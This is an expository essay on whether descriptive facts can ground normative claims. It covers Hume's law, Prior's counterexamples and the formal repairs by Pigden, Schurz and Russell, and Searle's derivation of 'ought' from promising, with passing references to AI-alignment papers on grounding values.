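# Can Descriptive Facts Ground Normative Claims? The Is-Ought Gap and Pre-Normative Values

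## What it means to ground an "ought" in an "is"

The is-ought problem is the question of whether claims about what people ought to do can rest on claims about how things are. The is-ought gap is the apparent lack of a valid step from claims about how things are to claims about what people ought to do. Philosophers trace the problem to one paragraph in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). It arises for anyone who presents survival, security or flourishing as a plain fact about human beings and hopes to build standards of conduct on it.

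A small case shows where the gap lies. Suppose that the following is true of a village and its well (the figures are stipulations, and nothing depends on the real toxicity of arsenic):

1. The water in the well contains 5 milligrams of arsenic per litre.
2. Anyone who drinks such water every day will die of it.
3. Some villagers will drink from the well every day unless the council closes it.
4. If the council closes the well, those villagers will drink from a clean spring instead, and live.

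Therefore:

5. The council ought to close the well.

Nearly everyone who hears (1) to (4) will accept (5). Yet the word "ought" turns up in (5) and nowhere before it. A councillor who granted all four premises and still denied the conclusion would be callous, but he would not have contradicted himself. More facts of the same kind do not seem to help. A chemist can refine the figure in (1) and a doctor can describe the deaths in detail, and the councillor can grant all of that too. The argument lacks a premise such as this one:

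(B) The council ought to do whatever prevents deaths in the village.

Adding (B) makes the argument valid, but (B) is too strong as stated, since the council could also prevent a death or two by forbidding anyone to climb a ladder. A more careful version would apply only to measures that are cheap and wrong nobody, and "wrong" is another normative word.

### The terms

Premises (1) to (4) are descriptive claims, which describe how things are, not how they should be or whether they are good. The conclusion and (B) are normative claims, which concern what ought to be done, what there is reason to do, or what is good or bad. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), a paper on the ethics of machines, makes a similar distinction and gives "Many people find bluffing to be okay" as one example of a descriptive statement. This statement reports people's opinions but leaves open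 whether bluffing is okay. Similarly, a survey in which every villager answered that the council ought to close the well would add another descriptive premise to the argument, even though the answers contain the word "ought". Getting from the survey to (5) would take a further premise, that the council ought to do what the villagers think it ought to do.

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) distinguishes deontic normative claims, which use words like "right", "wrong", "must" and "may", from evaluative ones, which use words like "good", "bad" and "better than". In the village example, "the deaths would be bad" is an evaluative claim. A person could accept it and still deny that the council has any duty to act, perhaps because wells are the landowner's responsibility. An argument that starts from facts about the arsenic may therefore need two extra premises, one to reach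 "bad" and another to reach "ought".

It is harder to say what distinguishes the normative from everything else. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* acknowledges this difficulty and relies on readers to recognise the normative when they see it. Derek Parfit argued that philosophers who seem to disagree about normativity are using the word with different meanings, and Finlay (2019) examines this claim at length in *Defining Normativity*. The definition above is neutral on whether Parfit is right.

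A bridge principle is a premise that links a descriptive condition to a normative conclusion, as (B) does. If O stands for "it ought to be that", then a bridge principle, as the logician Gerhard Schurz defines it, contains some letter that appears both inside and outside the scope of an O. "Ought implies can" is an example: if OA, then A is possible. The pattern behind (B) is another: if A prevents deaths, then OA.

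Some bridge principles are true by definition. "Fritz has no wife" follows from "Fritz is a bachelor" only with the help of "No bachelor has a wife", a premise that nobody who knows the words can refuse. The philosopher Charles Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, calls such a premise an analytic bridge principle. (B) seems different, because rejecting it seems to show bad character rather than a poor grasp of English. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper on AI alignment, flatly asserts that no one can derive the bridge from further facts. Many philosophers would dispute this, and most arguments about grounding are really about where a bridge principle could come from.

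Merely supplying a premise that links an "is" to an "ought" is easy. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* considers the premise that machines ought to reflect the preferences and values that people are observed to have. With this premise, the results of any survey of those preferences and values would support a valid argument for a rule of machine conduct. But the paper rejects the premise because people regularly behave in ways that no machine should copy.

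A pre-normative value is a feature, such as survival, that its proponents claim can be described without normative terms and still serve as a basis for standards. This is a working definition, since the phrase has no settled meaning in philosophy. Survival seems to allow such a description, because a census can show who is alive. Flourishing is a harder case, because describing a life as flourishing may already mean calling it good. Calling survival a "value" is also ambiguous. It can mean that people do value survival, which is a descriptive claim, or that survival is worth valuing, which is a normative one.

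*Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) is a clear example of this approach. It proposes five values that it describes as grounded in survival and "naturalistic", meaning that they are part of human nature. The values can be read narrowly as the minimum needed to stay alive, or broadly as the foundation of individual and social flourishing.

### Hume's paragraph

The is-ought paragraph closes a section of the *Treatise* (Book 3, Part 1, Section 1) in which Hume argues that people do not tell virtue from vice by reason. Earlier in the section, he points out that a sapling that overtops and kills its parent oak stands in the same relation to it as a child who murders a father. Nobody blames the sapling, so he concludes that vice cannot consist in such relations. He also argues that a person who examines the facts of a wilful murder will find motives, passions and thoughts, but no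 further fact that is the vice, until he looks inward and finds his own disapproval.

Hume then complains that writers on morals reason for a while in the usual way about God or human affairs, then suddenly switch from "is" to "ought" in every sentence. Since "ought" "expresses some new relation or affirmation", he thinks they should explain how it can follow from entirely different premises, which "seems altogether inconceivable". Pigden persuasively explains why the remark comes at this point. John Locke had suggested that moral truths might be proved by demonstration, which would require them either to be self-evident or to follow from something self-evident. Hume believed he had already ruled out self-evident moral truths, and this paragraph rules out the second possibility.

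Scholars disagree about how much Hume meant by this passage, which is among the most disputed in his work. Alasdair MacIntyre proposed in 1959 that Hume was only asking for an explanation, which he thought he could give. The wording allows this reading, since Hume writes "seems" and asks for a reason without denying that there is one. Hume's own practice is better evidence. He seems to move from an "is" to a moral verdict when he classes celibacy, fasting and self-denial, the "monkish virtues", as vices because they are harmful and disagreeable to the people who have them or to others.

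Hsueh Qu, in *Laying Down Hume's Law*, is not convinced. Hume makes a very similar demand about induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, and there he plainly thinks nobody can meet it. Qu also finds an unstated premise in Hume's argument about the monkish virtues, that qualities that are harmful and disagreeable in this way are vices, and shows that Hume had all but stated it shortly before. With this premise added, the argument has the same structure as the well example with (B) restored. MacIntyre had anticipated this reply and answered that such a premise would be a compressed definition, not a moral principle. The dispute is then about the status of Hume's bridge principle rather than his logic.

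According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the prevailing twentieth-century reading treats the paragraph as a thesis of logic, that no normative conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises. R. M. Hare endorsed this thesis, which concerns only deduction, and called it Hume's law. Qu holds that Hume also ruled out probable inference. If Hume's point was only about deduction, the coming deaths might still be excellent evidence that the council ought to act, as smoke is evidence of fire. On Qu's interpretation, they are no evidence at all until someone adds a normative premise.

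Some readers go further and take Hume to deny that facts bear on morals at all, either because values are not matters of fact or because moral judgments only express feelings. The second view, on which moral judgments do not state facts and are neither true nor false, is called non-cognitivism. It fits the passage about disapproval in one's own breast but fits badly with what Hume writes afterwards. In the next section of the *Treatise* he writes that a character is virtuous or vicious because viewing it causes a particular kind of pleasure or uneasiness, and he later traces much of this feeling to the spectator's sympathy with the person being judged. His second *Enquiry*, quoted in Pigden's *On the Triviality of Hume's Law*, defines virtue as whatever quality gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation".

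If a councillor reads that the well water contains arsenic, shrugs and leaves the well open, and onlookers with no stake in the matter disapprove, then his indifference is a vice by Hume's definition. Besides that definition, the argument uses only facts about the arsenic and about people's feelings. Pigden concludes that Hume accepted a bridge principle between facts and morals and thought it was true by definition. According to Pigden, the principle would connect the two only if all humans shared one moral sense, and he finds neither the definition nor the shared sense very plausible.

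In the *Treatise*, Hume writes that people do not infer that a character is virtuous from the fact that it pleases them; in feeling that it pleases them in a particular way, they feel that it is virtuous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some interpreters who build on this role of feeling. They hold that people must first get the ideas of virtue and vice from sentiment, but can then reason to moral conclusions from facts about how traits affect observers.

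### Three kinds of autonomy

Suppose that Hume's law is true. People have often concluded that moral facts must then be facts of a special kind, or that there are none. Pigden regards this as a mistake, and he separates three theses that all go by the name of the autonomy of ethics:

- Logical autonomy: logic alone never leads from non-moral premises to a moral conclusion.
- Semantic autonomy: no moral word means the same as any non-moral expression, and no bridge principle between the moral and the non-moral is true by definition.
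- Ontological autonomy: moral judgments can be true only if there are peculiarly moral facts or properties to make them true.

He frames them for moral claims, and each has a counterpart for normative claims in general. In the abstract of his earlier paper, *Logic and the autonomy of ethics* (1989), he distinguishes the semantic thesis, which concerns predicates, from the ontological thesis, which concerns properties.

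Logical autonomy does not imply semantic autonomy. Pigden illustrates this with hedgehogs. Logic alone yields no conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that mention only *Erinaceus europaeus*, because the word "hedgehog" is not in the premises. The only exceptions are conclusions that would still follow if any other such word replaced "hedgehog". Yet Pigden holds that the two expressions have the same meaning. Semantic autonomy does not imply ontological autonomy either. "Water" and "H2O" differ in meaning, which is why it took a discovery to connect them, but water is H2O. Similarly, "good" might be identical to some natural property even if the terms for them differ in meaning, although G. E. Moore thought otherwise.

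In the well example, logical autonomy means that (5) does not follow from (1) to (4) by logic. Semantic autonomy adds that no definition of "ought" will close the gap either. Ontological autonomy means that if the council ought to act, this is a further fact about the world, beyond the arsenic and the deaths. A person can hold the logical thesis and reject the other two. On Pigden's reading, Hume held the logical thesis and rejected the semantic one. Pigden himself is an error theorist, who thinks that judgments such as "murder is wrong" aim at truth and are all false, so he has no naturalist theory of his own to protect. The logical thesis still needs careful wording, because Arthur Prior devised valid arguments that appear to violate it.

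### Five senses of "ground"

The claim that the facts about the well ground the council's duty can mean several things. One is that (5) can be derived from (1) to (4), either by logic alone or by logic together with definitions.

It can also mean that shared rules connect the fact to the duty. Suppose that the village has a charter under which the council must close any well with more than 1 milligram of arsenic per litre. Given (1), the council ought, under the charter, to close this one. In Pigden's example, if Carlsen has just put Anand in check, then according to the rules of chess Anand ought to move his king, block the attack or take the attacking piece. John Searle thought that promises similarly yield an "ought" from a fact about what somebody said. His critics dispute whether that "ought" still holds without the words "according to the rules".

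A bolder claim is that a normative fact is identical to some natural fact, as water is identical to H2O. On this view, the fact that the council ought to close the well might be the fact that closing it would cause less suffering than anything else the council could do.

Metaphysical explanation doesn't require identity. One fact grounds another, in this sense, when the second holds because of the first, as a plate is fragile because of the way its molecules hold together. It may be that the council ought to close the well *because* people will otherwise die, even if the duty and the deaths are separate facts and the duty can't be logically derived from the deaths. Qu mentions Barry Maguire's version of Hume's law for this kind of explanation, on which non-ethical facts alone never fully ground an ethical fact. On that version, the deaths could still be part of the explanation, with a principle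 like (B) supplying the rest.

Lastly, a fact can be a precondition. The villagers must be alive to do anything they care about, whether that is raising children, keeping promises, worshipping or arguing about ethics. A precondition argument starts from this dependence and concludes that someone ought to secure what the rest depends on. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* describes its five values as "logically grounded in human survival as a precondition for ethics". This phrase conflates derivation with precondition. The claim that ethics needs living people and the claim that this logically implies a duty to keep them alive need separate arguments.

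## Whether logic lets an "ought" follow from an "is"

The failure of the well argument proves little by itself. Under Hume's law, no valid argument has purely descriptive premises and a normative conclusion, so a single counterexample would refute it. In a 1949 book, the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior defended the law on the ground that a valid inference can't yield anything that isn't already in its premises. He changed his mind in *The autonomy of ethics* (Prior, 1960), where he presented several arguments that he thought were counterexamples.

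### Prior's dilemma

His best-known counterexample uses three sentences, which Pigden simplifies as follows:

- (T) Tea-drinking is common in England.
- (N) All New Zealanders ought to be shot.
- (M) Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

The "or" in (M) is inclusive, so (M) is true if at least one of its halves is true. (T) is clearly descriptive and (N) is clearly normative, but (M) is a mixture.

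Two arguments connect these sentences, and both are valid in ordinary logic. The adding argument goes from (T) to (M). If tea-drinking is common in England, then at least one half of (M) is true, whatever the other half is. Logicians call this rule addition. The eliminating argument goes from (M) and the denial of (T) to (N). If at least one half of (M) is true and the half about tea is false, the half about New Zealanders must be true.

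If (M) is normative, the adding argument goes from a descriptive premise to a normative conclusion. If (M) is descriptive, the eliminating argument goes from two descriptive premises to a normative conclusion. Either way, Hume's law is false in its simple form. Brown's *Two Versions of Hume's Law* (2015) shows that the same method works with any normative sentence and any descriptive sentence whose negation is also descriptive, provided that every sentence is either normative or descriptive. For example, (M) could be replaced with "Either the water contains arsenic or the council ought to close the well."

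Prior gave other examples of an "ought" that follows from an "is". If no man is over 20 feet tall, then no man over 20 feet tall ought to sit in an ordinary chair. If undertakers are church officers, then undertakers ought to be reverent if church officers ought to be.

These arguments look like tricks. J. M. Shorter, a colleague of Prior's, objected that they are useless for deciding what to do. A person who believes (M) only because she believes (T) learns nothing from it about how to treat New Zealanders. If she later discovers that tea-drinking is rare in England, she will give up (M) and won't go on to infer (N). But the objection does not save Hume's law. *Logic and the autonomy of ethics* cites MacIntyre's warning that if philosophers amend the law merely to exclude the known counterexamples, they have no reason to think the next one will be harmless too. They need an amended law they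 can prove, and Pigden, Schurz and Gillian Russell have each supplied one.

### Replacing the "ought"

Pigden starts by observing that Prior's trick works equally well with the word "hedgehog". It follows from (T) that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. Likewise, if no man is over 20 feet tall, then no man over 20 feet tall is a hedgehog. These conclusions contain the word "hedgehog" but are no use for learning about hedgehogs.

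He calls an expression vacuous in the conclusion of a valid argument if any other expression of the same grammatical type could replace it throughout that conclusion and leave the argument valid. In the adding argument, the "ought" in (M) is vacuous because (M) follows from (T) whether its second half is that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, that they ought not to be, or that they are hedgehogs. Prior had treated the undertakers example as different from the others because the argument fails if only one of its two "oughts" changes. But the definition requires replacement throughout the conclusion, and the argument stays valid if both change in the same way. The conclusion could then be that if church officers are hedgehogs, undertakers are hedgehogs.

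Pigden's amended law is that an "ought" can't occur non-vacuously in the conclusion of a valid argument unless it also occurs in the premises. His proof applies to "hedgehog" as much as to "ought", and it runs by contradiction:

1. Suppose that "hedgehog" occurs non-vacuously in the conclusion of a valid argument and nowhere in the premises.
2. Then some replacement, say "hero", makes the argument invalid. In some situation the premises are true and the conclusion about heroes is false.
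3. Now keep the original wording but let "hedgehog" mean hero. The premises are still true in that situation, because they don't contain the word. The conclusion is false.
4. But no interpretation of a valid argument makes its premises true and its conclusion false. So the original argument was not valid after all.

The amended law survives both of Prior's arguments. The "ought" is vacuous in the adding argument, and in the eliminating argument it occurs in (M), which is now a premise. On this account, whether (M) is normative depends on the argument in which it occurs.

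The weak point is step 3, which allows a word to change its meaning freely. Logicians don't allow this for logical words such as "and" and "not", so the proof does not cover "ought" if it is a logical word too. Deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission, treats it as one. Most systems of deontic logic include the theorem that nothing both ought to be the case and ought not to be. As a theorem, it follows from any premises, including purely descriptive ones. Its "oughts" are not vacuous, because replacing "ought" with "might" gives the absurd result that nothing both might be the case and might not be. Pigden responds by denying that deontic logic is really logic.

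### Replacing what the "ought" applies to

In *The Is-Ought Problem* (1997), Schurz treats "ought" as a logical operator, "it ought to be that", which attaches to whole sentences. He proves an amended version of Hume's law, the Generalized Hume Thesis, for a wide range of deontic logics. The thesis says that if a conclusion follows from premises that contain no "ought", then the descriptive terms inside the conclusion's "oughts" can be replaced with others and the inference will still be valid.

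In the adding argument, this means that "it ought to be that all New Zealanders are shot" could be replaced with "it ought to be that all New Zealanders are pampered". The theorem about conflicting obligations allows the same kind of substitution, since it holds whatever the obligations are about. Pigden illustrates the general result by supposing that descriptive premises entailed "If power necessarily corrupts, we ought to eschew power". They would then also entail that, if power necessarily corrupts, we ought *not* to eschew it. Descriptive premises may therefore entail some formal truths about obligation, but none that recommends an action over its opposite.

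This thesis holds only for systems without bridge principles. The restriction matters because many philosophers regard "ought implies can", which is a bridge principle, as a truth of logic. Schurz has a further result for systems that include this principle, or the less familiar one that whatever must be the case ought to be. In these systems, a descriptive premise can imply that something ought to be so in certain circumstances only if it also implies that it *is* so in those circumstances. Such an "ought" would give no practical guidance, because it would apply only to what was going to happen anyway.

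### Changing which worlds are ideal

Pigden and Schurz both test for replaceable expressions. In *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2021), Gillian Russell looks instead at what makes a sentence true, an approach she extends in her book *Barriers to Entailment* (2023). Her models consist of possible worlds, one of which is the actual world. At least one world in each model is "superb", meaning that everything there is as it ought to be. An ordinary descriptive sentence is true in the model if it is true in the actual world. "It ought to be that all New Zealanders are shot" is true if they are all shot in every superb world.

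Russell counts a sentence as normative if it is true in some model and could be made false there by changing only which worlds are superb, while the worlds and everything that happens in them stay the same. The model places no moral limits on which worlds can be superb, so even a change to bad ideals counts.

This model has just two worlds, Peace and Carnage. In Peace, which is the actual world, tea-drinking is common in England and nobody has shot any New Zealanders. In Carnage, tea-drinking is rare there and somebody has shot all New Zealanders. The table shows what happens to Prior's sentences when the superb world changes.

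| Sentence | Only Carnage is superb | Only Peace is superb |
|---|---|---|
| (T) Tea-drinking is common in England | True | True |
| (N) All New Zealanders ought to be shot | True | False |
| (M) Either (T) or (N) | True | True |

(T) stays true after the change because it depends only on what people drink in the actual world. (N) becomes false, so it is normative. (M) stays true in this model, but only because (T) is true. If tea-drinking were rare in Peace as well, (M) would be true when Carnage is superb, because (N) would be true, and false when Peace is superb. One such model is enough to make (M) normative.

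The adding argument therefore goes from a descriptive premise to a normative conclusion, and Hume's law needs an exception. Russell's theorem is that descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion unless, in every model where the premises are true, the conclusion is true whichever worlds are superb. The proof is that if this condition fails, there is a model where the premises are true and changing which worlds are superb makes the conclusion false. The premises are descriptive, so they remain true after the change. The argument then has true premises and a false conclusion, so it is invalid.

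The adding argument satisfies the "unless" clause. If (T) is true, it stays true whichever worlds are superb, and so does (M), because (T) entails it. The eliminating argument is not a counterexample either, because its premises, taken together, are not descriptive. In the version of the model where tea-drinking is rare in Peace, (M) and the denial of (T) are both true when Carnage is superb, but (M) is false when Peace is superb.

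"Ought implies can" also falls under the exception. George Mavrodes pointed out in 1964 that this principle seems to refute Hume's law, because it lets us infer from "the council can't close the well" that it is not the case that the council ought to close it. In Russell's models, if no possible world contains a closed well, then no superb world does either, so the conclusion holds whichever worlds are superb.

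The "unless" clause allows only a narrow exception. Changing which worlds are superb never makes a true descriptive premise false, so any conclusion that descriptive premises entail must also stay true. Facts alone can therefore entail an "ought" claim only if that claim would hold under any ideals. This is why the argument in the well example fails. A model in which its four premises are true can include a world where the council leaves the well open and villagers die. If that world is superb, the premises remain true but it is false that the council ought to close the well. The callous councillor's position is therefore consistent, even though his ideals are terrible.

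An earlier version of this approach, which Russell developed with Greg Restall, set a stricter test. A sentence was normative only if *every* model in which it was true allowed a change that made it false. (M) fails that test, and it did not count as descriptive either, so the earlier law did not apply to it. Russell accepts Peter Vranas's objection that it would be strange to deny that (M) is normative. (M) is equivalent to "If tea-drinking is not common in England, all New Zealanders ought to be shot", which is exactly the kind of premise someone would need to add to derive (N) from the rarity of tea-drinking.

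### Briefer replies to Prior

Brown thinks that Hume's law is ambiguous. "The premises are not moral" can mean that no single premise is moral, as "the pencils are green" means that each pencil is green. It can also mean that the premises are not moral as a group, as "the pencils are scattered" describes the pencils as a group. Prior's dilemma refutes the law on the first reading but not on the second. Telling someone "You are either a genius or an idiot" is not offensive, and neither is telling them "You are no genius", but telling them both is. Similarly, (M) and the denial of (T) may be moral only in combination.

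A drawback of this reply is that Brown has to deny that "All Australians are morally depraved" is a moral sentence. Together with "No Australians are morally depraved", it entails that there are no Australians, which is plainly not a moral claim. Brown says the sentence sounds moral because a speaker who uttered it would normally imply that some Australians exist and are depraved.

Toomas Karmo conceded in 1988 that some valid arguments derive an "ought" from an "is" but claimed that none of them is sound, meaning valid with true premises. Maitzen (1998), in *Closing the 'Is-Ought' Gap*, offers a counterexample. Its first premise is that some ethical sentences are true, and its second is that either no ethical sentence is true or torturing babies just for fun is wrong. It concludes that torturing babies just for fun is wrong. Maitzen argues that neither premise is itself ethical. The second,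 for example, would be true in a world where no ethical sentence was true, so it can't be an ethical sentence in that world. Even if he is right about each premise, Brown's second reading of the law still holds, because the two premises jointly imply a moral conclusion and so count as moral when taken together.

Beall (2011), in *A neglected reply to Prior's dilemma*, rejects the rule of addition. He suggests that "ought" sentences may sometimes be neither true nor false, and uses a logic that gives such sentences a third value. In this logic, a compound sentence takes the third value if any part of it does. (T) could then be true while (M) was not, so the adding argument would be invalid. This reply explains too little, because Prior's trick also works with sentences about hedgehogs, which are true or false in the ordinary way. Those sentences need another explanation, which would probably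 work for "ought" as well.

### Deep or trivial?

Schurz and Pigden both think an amended version of Hume's law is true, but they disagree about its importance. Schurz thinks it reveals something special about moral concepts, while Pigden thinks it is an instance of a general fact about logic, and no more remarkable than the law that premises that don't mention hedgehogs can't entail a non-vacuous conclusion about hedgehogs.

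The disagreement matters because philosophers have often used Hume's law to support non-cognitivism. They argue that moral judgments don't follow from statements of fact because moral judgments express feelings or prescribe actions rather than state facts. But if conclusions about hedgehogs are just as hard to derive from premises that don't mention hedgehogs, the simpler explanation is that logic generally doesn't let a conclusion introduce a new subject, whether or not moral judgments state facts.

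Pigden admits that this answer is unavailable if Schurz is right that "ought" is a logical word. In deontic logic, whether something ought to be so depends on the ideal worlds, not on how the actual world is. A non-cognitivist could suggest that this is because moral judgments prescribe how the world should be rather than describe it. As an error theorist, Pigden openly dislikes this result and tries to block it by attacking deontic logic.

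Pigden's best example is Orestes, who had a duty to kill Clytemnestra because she had murdered his father, and a duty not to kill her because she was his mother. Many systems of deontic logic treat this as a contradiction. Yet audiences have always understood the story, and a principle that rules out a conceivable situation is not a truth of logic. Most systems also imply that the truths of logic ought to be the case, which Pigden considers close to nonsense. Russell objects that Pigden's conception of logic is too narrow for a debate about Hume's law, because it would exclude the step from "it is raining" to "it is possible that it is raining", which nearly everyone would accept as valid. The Orestes example is convincing against one axiom, but it doesn't show that "ought" has no logic.

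This dispute mattered less by 2025 than it had seemed to. In a review of Russell's *Barriers to Entailment*, Pigden (2025) calls the book brilliant and concedes that his own repair fails if deontic logics are genuine logics. He still denies that Hume's law supports non-cognitivism, but he now has an argument that works even if "ought" is a logical word. It rests on Russell's discovery that other, less controversial barriers to entailment behave the same way.

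### Other barriers

One of these barriers separates particular claims from universal ones. The fact that Burgess and Maclean, two of the Cambridge spies, fled to Russia does not entail that all the Cambridge spies did. Another barrier separates claims about the past and present from claims about the future. Both barriers seem obvious, but Prior's trick refutes the simple form of each. "Moore was an Apostle" (a member of a Cambridge society) entails that either Moore was an Apostle or all the Cambridge spies were Apostles. It also entails that either Moore was an Apostle or a climate catastrophe will kill billions. Each conclusion raises the same dilemma as (M).

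The same kind of repair works for these other barriers. "All the Cambridge spies fled to Russia" is true in a model containing only Burgess and Maclean, but becomes false when Blunt, who stayed in Britain, is added. "Burgess and Maclean fled to Russia" remains true however many spies the model contains. For claims about the future, Russell keeps the past and present fixed and changes what happens later. There are exceptions here as well. For example, if it is raining now, it follows that at some future time it will have rained, because no change to the future can undo the present rain. In her 2021 paper, Russell presents all these barriers and Hume's law as instances of a single theorem with one "unless" clause.

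The barriers exist because premises of one kind leave open what the conclusion depends on, whether that is the existence of more spies, the events of next year or the choice of ideals. Nobody concludes from the barrier about universal claims that such claims merely express feelings, or from the barrier about the future that predictions can't be true or false. Some philosophers hold that claims about an open future lack a truth value, but they argue from the nature of time. Pigden therefore concludes that Hume's law doesn't support the view that value claims are non-factual.

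This also weakens the argument that he feared Schurz's account might give non-cognitivists. A prediction's truth depends on later events rather than the present, but that does not make it a prescription. Non-cognitivism may still be true, but its defenders need other arguments.

### Arguments with a bridge

Hume's law has no bearing on the well argument once it includes (B), the premise that the council ought to do whatever prevents deaths in the village. In Russell's terms, (B) is true on some choices of superb worlds and false on others, so the enlarged set of premises is normative and her theorem does not apply. The theorem therefore gives no reason to accept or reject (B).

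*Logic and the autonomy of ethics* retells an example from theology that the young Prior used. A believer argues that he ought to do something because God commands it. The argument is invalid without the premise that he ought to do whatever God commands. Hume's law requires him to supply that premise, which he might defend as true by definition, as a report of an identity between what is right and what God commands, or as a basic moral principle. A naturalist who replaces God's commands with facts about suffering or human need has the same options, because logical autonomy implies neither semantic nor ontological autonomy.

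Hume's law is also compatible with supervenience, the thesis that two cases cannot differ normatively without differing descriptively. Even if the facts about the well make it necessary that the council ought to act, the principle connecting those facts to the duty is not a truth of logic. Searle's derivation of an "ought" from a promise raises a similar question about whether the rules of promising supply such a principle. Someone who bases a duty on the human need for clean water breaks Hume's law only if they claim that the need entails the duty by logic alone.

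## Promises, roles and the rules of institutions

Hume's law concerns logic alone, so it leaves room for a derivation that also draws on the meanings of words. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, offered the best-known one. It runs from something a man called Jones said to something he ought to do:

1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. Jones promised to pay Smith the money.
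3. Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay it.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay it.
5. Jones ought to pay it.

Searle adds premises at each step and claims that none of them has to be a value judgment.

| Step | Added premises | What Searle takes them to be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | In conditions C, anyone who utters those words promises to pay. Conditions C hold. | A fact about English usage and an empirical assumption |
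| 2 to 3 | To promise is to place oneself under an obligation to do the thing promised. | A tautology |
| 3 to 4 | Anyone who has placed himself under an obligation is under it, other things being equal. Other things are equal. | A tautology and an assumption that need not be evaluative |
| 4 to 5 | People ought to do what they are under an obligation to do, other things being equal. Other things are equal. | The same |

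Conditions C are ordinary facts. Jones and Smith are both conscious and speak English, and Jones is serious, sober and not acting in a play. The "other things being equal" clause is there because obligations can lapse or be outweighed. Smith might release Jones from the debt, which would block the step to line 4, or Jones might have a prior obligation that matters more, which would block the step to line 5.

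Weighing a promise against a rival obligation may well require a moral judgment. Searle replies that when nobody can give any reason against paying, there is nothing to weigh. If a critic still thinks the "other things being equal" clause is evaluative, Searle moves it into the conclusion, which becomes "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay." This conclusion is still an "ought", and Searle insists that it is categorical, meaning that it does not depend on whether Jones wants to stay on good terms with Smith.

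### Brute facts and institutional facts

Searle explains the derivation by distinguishing brute facts from institutional ones. Brute facts hold whether or not there are human institutions. Cowry shells, an example that Tieffenbach uses, would still exist if all humans disappeared, but money would not. Institutional facts depend on constitutive rules, which create the activity they govern. Nobody could checkmate an opponent before there were rules of chess, whereas people could eat before there were table manners. Searle gives constitutive rules the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, uttering certain words counts as promising in the right context.

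Other institutions besides promising also seem to produce obligations in this way. Frank Hindriks points out that a one-dollar bill is legal tender in the United States, so a creditor is obligated to accept it as payment for a debt. The premises are facts about a piece of paper, who issued it and what Americans collectively accept.

Hindriks credits G. E. M. Anscombe with inspiring Searle's argument. In "On Brute Facts" (1958), she imagines ordering potatoes from a grocer, who delivers them and sends a bill. She now owes him money. On her account, facts are brute only relative to other descriptions. The order and the delivery are brute relative to the debt. The debt is one of the facts that are brute relative to her being a bilker, someone who dodges what she owes.

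The order and delivery do not strictly entail the debt, because the whole transaction might have been a scene in an amateur film. But Anscombe points out that, in the same way, the grocer's having potatoes carted to her house does not strictly entail that he supplied her with them. Anyone who finds a mysterious gap between the delivery and the debt should therefore find one between these two plain facts. Her claim is more modest than Searle's, since she relies on normal circumstances and doesn't try to list them all.

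### Whether accepting the institution is a moral commitment

R. M. Hare replied to Searle the same year in "The Promising Game" (published in Polish as *Gra w obiecywanie*, 1984), focusing on the first two steps of Searle's argument. If promising is by definition placing oneself under an obligation, Searle's premises for those steps combine into the single statement that, in conditions C, anyone who utters Jones's words places himself under an obligation to pay. Hare asks what kind of statement this is.

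Hare compares it with a rule of baseball that a player who meets certain conditions, which he calls E, must leave the field. "According to the rules of baseball, a player who meets conditions E must leave the field" is a tautology, because those rules define baseball. Without its opening phrase, the sentence is an instruction to players. If the rules were all tautologies, a player could comply with them just by talking about baseball correctly, without ever leaving the field.

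Hare thinks that the combined premise about promising is also a moral principle. It would be a tautology only if it began "according to the institution of promising". If we instead read it as a report of the rules English speakers accept, the derivation shows only that English speakers hold that Jones ought to pay, which is a report of people's views, like the survey of the villagers about their well.

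To show that the principle is more than a point of vocabulary, Hare imagines a society where people have obligations, such as feeding the children they choose to have, but cannot take one on just by speaking. Someone suggests that they start saying "I hereby place myself under an obligation". The others are baffled because they don't see how the words could create an obligation. The person who made the suggestion has to persuade them to accept a principle that people must do what they say they will do when they use these words. If they accept it, they will have to do things that they did not have to do before.

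Hare's most damaging point is that Searle needs "promise" to have two meanings. The premise about usage is true by definition if "promise" means uttering the words in conditions C, and the premise about obligation is true by definition if it means taking on an obligation. No single meaning makes both true by definition, so at least one needs other support.

Hare says less about the steps from line 3 to line 5. He holds that they rely on another substantive rule, that people who took on an obligation still ought to do what they undertook unless they have already done it. Searle seems to have the better case, because his clause already covers release and conflict, and it is hard to see how someone could take on an obligation without then having one.

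Flew (1964), in *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, makes a similar objection. A person can meet every empirical condition for being called an infidel, but a speaker who rejects the values the word implies can decline to use it and speak of "what they call an infidel". Similarly, a speaker could consistently report that Jones did what people call promising. Flew admits that this would be perverse, since no tolerable society could do without promises, but he sees nothing illogical in it.

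Searle partly anticipated this in the 1964 paper, where he argues that a parallel derivation about what people *call* promising does not refute the derivation about promising itself. He also distinguishes questions about an institution from questions within it. Whether people ought to have the institution of promising is a real question, but he thinks that asking within the institution whether one ought to keep a promise is as empty as asking whether triangles have three sides.

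In *Speech Acts* (1969), Searle answers the charge that his argument depends on a commitment to the institution of promising. He agrees that anyone who says literally that Jones promised is committed to saying that Jones took on an obligation. But he thinks this commitment comes from the meaning of the word and involves no approval of promising. Even a nihilist who believes that nobody should keep promises can say, without contradiction, that Jones made one. Searle adds that a person who tried to avoid all such commitments would have to give up language, since assertions carry commitments too.

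This reply saves the derivation by weakening its conclusion. Hare describes a Machiavellian politician who makes promises but privately believes he has no duty to keep them. Hare and Searle can agree that the politician is consistent, but then the "ought" that follows from his promise must be one he can acknowledge without intending to act on it. Tsohatzidis (2020), in *Searle's derivation of promissory obligation*, sets out the 1969 version, which concludes only that the promiser ought, *as regards that obligation*, to do what he promised, and the politician can accept that conclusion. Leo Zaibert and Barry Smith, in *The Varieties of Normativity*, describe Searle's sense of "ought" as humble and very different from the one that has long occupied moral philosophers.

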